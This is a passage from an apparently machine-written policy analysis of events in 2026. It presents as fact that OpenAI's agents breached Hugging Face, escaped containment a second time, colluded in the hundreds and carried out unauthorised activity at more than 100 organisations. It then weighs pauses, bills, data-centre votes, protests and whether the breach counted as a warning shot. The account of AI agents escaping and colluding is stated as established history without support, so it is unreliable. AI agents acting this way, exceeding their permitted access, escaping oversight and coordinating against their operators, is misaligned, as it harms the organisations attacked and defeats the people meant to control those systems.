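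The breach caused OpenAI's August pause, Hawley's inquiry and a broad review of what OpenAI's agents had been doing. That review led the company to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. The breach probably also contributed to the September letter, since supporters of a pause cited agents that escaped and colluded.

The breach's effect on public opinion is hard to separate from the effect of a resignation. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Tens of thousands of people then joined Pause AI UK, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Foot attributes the surge to both the hacking stories and the warnings of extinction, while the group's director gave Coxon most of the credit. The breach may have drawn attention to Coxon's warning, or the reverse.

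Some talks with China began before July. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and both governments called the November session "the next exchange", which suggests that officials had talked before. The breach may have made an incident channel seem more urgent, but there is no good evidence that it caused the agreement.

### Bills, state laws and a European delay

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence in early September. In the same month Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, proposed a similar law. His bill defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities". This definition avoids a computation limit, which better algorithms would soon make obsolete. But a regulator would have to decide whether an unfinished model could overpower a state, and there is no accepted test for that. Bills from individual members of Parliament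 rarely pass without government support.

American states had passed AI laws before the breach. California's law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law stops a company from training a more capable model, but prosecutors and journalists can hold a company to its published plan. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited AI systems from providing therapy.

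In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House therefore also opposes rules much milder than a pause.

On 27 July 2026, at about the time of the breach, the European Union postponed requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. Officials had been preparing the delay since 2025, so it wasn't a reaction to the breach, and they went ahead despite two weeks of bad news about AI agents.

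### Data centres and the midterm elections

Local opposition to data centres has had the most success at the ballot box and has a separate history. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of this opposition to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black environmental groups challenged the pollution from an xAI site. An organiser in Florida said that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door.

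On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by one count, and sided with the industry in only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other trackers counted up to 46, partly because they disagree about what to include. The measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes, according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that one in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can reverse it. At least six places voted to ban construction and stop every planned project.

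Mother Jones also reports that citizens, rather than elected officials, proposed more than half of the measures, and that 77% of those voting on the measures rejected data centres. Technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to a group that opposes data centres. If that ratio is roughly right, the results suggest that money has limited influence on a question voters understand and can decide directly.

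Local bans on data centers have had little effect on AI development so far. A company that one town rejects can usually build in another. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to bring online by 2027.

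A statewide limit would be harder to avoid. Democrats who had campaigned partly on a moratorium on data centres won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. Texas matters most because it accounts for about a quarter of the US data-centre capacity due by 2030. But a governor may not be able to impose a moratorium without the state legislature, and analysts think tighter regulation is more likely than broad bans.

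Trump has tried to reduce the anger without slowing construction. He got technology companies to promise to pay their own electricity costs and required data centres to pay a dividend to nearby communities. Sterri and Skjelbred expect concessions like these to weaken a movement for a halt. The concessions came too late to change the November votes, but they address the complaint about electricity bills that brought many people to the polls.

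*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. In an exit poll for NBC, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, which supports this claim. But the question combined AI research with local construction, and in a Wisconsin poll, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

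AI companies and their critics also spent heavily on candidates through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on US elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that these groups spent $79 million on 68 races for Congress. Leading the Future, the network to which Brockman donated, wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

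Neither network got clear value for its money. Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". But most Republicans backed by either network lost, so a general swing to the Democrats explains much of these losses. In June, Public First had spent about $15 million backing Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in a primary for a seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and he lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

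The new Congress meets in January 2027, nearly six months after the breach. Its Democratic majority could hold hearings and pass a bill, but overriding a Trump veto would take many Republican votes. A binding federal pause before January 2029 would therefore require either Trump's agreement or broad support in both parties.

### Protests and the calls for a halt in November

The first Pause AI UK protest, in 2023, had two participants. More than 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices in February 2026, and hundreds marched to Downing Street on 21 November, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). The protests have grown rapidly, but the November march was small compared with the tens of thousands of people who had joined the campaign in September, most of whom were apparently willing to sign up but not to march.

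Other protesters have different complaints. In September, about 30 robots chanted slogans outside Poland's Digital Affairs Ministry in Warsaw for a group that wanted rules to protect jobs. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to a London march on 5 December over misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage. These groups might form the broad coalition that Futerman recommends, but their shared demand is regulation, and few ask for a halt.

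The calls for a halt in late November followed news about what AI could do. An Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved maths problem, with help from the company's Claude model, but nobody has verified the proof. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Common Dreams reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, saying this could not wait until 2027. Sanders asked the new Democratic majority for the same and for a national moratorium on data centres.

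These calls are some evidence for the pathway in which awareness grows without a disaster, because an unverified mathematical result and an executive's opinion prompted them. However, the politicians Common Dreams quotes already supported a ban. Wang neither asked for a ban nor promised that Meta would slow down. The statistician Will Fithian criticised him for this and called for companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated with China. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the premise and argued that the danger came from the people who control AI.

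### The measures side by side

| Measure | Date | Trigger | Actor | Binding or voluntary | Development or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York safety laws | 2025 | Concern about catastrophic risk | State governments | Binding | Disclosure about development |
| Order on foreign access to two Anthropic models | 12 June 2026 | National security | US Commerce Department | Binding | Use |
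| Delay of high-risk duties | 27 July | Pressure to reduce the burden of rules | European Union | Loosens binding rules | Mostly use |
| Two-week training pause | August | Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | Voluntary | Development |
| US and UK bills to ban superintelligence | September | Fear of losing control | Individual legislators | Binding if passed | Both |
| Eleven-day training pause | 20 September | A second escape | OpenAI | Voluntary | Mostly development |
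| Channel for AI incidents | 25 September | Shared risks; partly earlier talks | US and China | Political promise | Information only |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Reported 28 September | Failed internal tests | OpenAI | Voluntary | Use |
| White House accord | 29 September | Probably the breach and the calls for a slower pace | Trump and six companies | Voluntary | Oversight of both |
| Local limits on data centres | 3 November | Bills, water and noise | Local voters | Mostly binding | Development, indirectly |
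| Tighter limits on AI chips | 16 November | Rivalry with China | US Commerce Department | Binding | Development in China |
| Humans in military decisions | 19 November | Shared risks | US and China | Political promise | Use |
| Delay of the next model by at least six weeks | End of November | Concern about the pace of progress | Anthropic | Voluntary | Development |

Only two of the responses in the table are binding limits that slow development. One was a set of votes about local buildings, and the other was meant to hold back a rival. Neither came from concern about losing control of AI. The measures that did come from that concern were voluntary, brief or not yet voted on.

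### Whether the breach was a warning shot

The ratings below measure the Hugging Face breach against the eight conditions for an effective warning shot. The researchers who proposed the conditions did not make these ratings.

| Condition | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Met | It happened with existing systems |
| Timely | Probably met | OpenAI could still contain the agents |
| Visceral | Weak | Nobody died, and the victim was a company few voters had heard of |
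| Sudden | Partly met | The attack took three days, but the details emerged over six weeks |
| Unexpected | Partly met | Experts had warned of escapes, but hundreds of agents cooperating surprised many people |
| Attributed to AI | Met | OpenAI acknowledged that its own agents were responsible |
| Backlash | Partly met | Researchers and campaigners turned against the pace of development; most voters were angrier about data centres |
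| Response available | Partly met | Bills and a draft treaty existed, but the president opposed binding rules |

Attribution is the strongest point, because OpenAI itself traced the attack to its own agents. People could still blame careless configuration, and OpenAI encouraged that view when it repaired the breach as a security problem that engineers could fix.

The breach also makes it easier to justify building more capable systems in response to an escape. OpenAI used its strongest models to look for holes in its own defences, and they found flaws that people had missed. An engineer can now cite this as evidence that containing the next model requires a very capable model to test the defences.

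The lack of visible harm may matter more than any other condition. Greg Jensen, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, predicted in September that governments would do nothing "until the AI starts killing people". Companies paused before AI had killed anyone, but governments have come closer to his prediction. By early December they had offered an inquiry, an accord they could not enforce and a channel for reporting future incidents.
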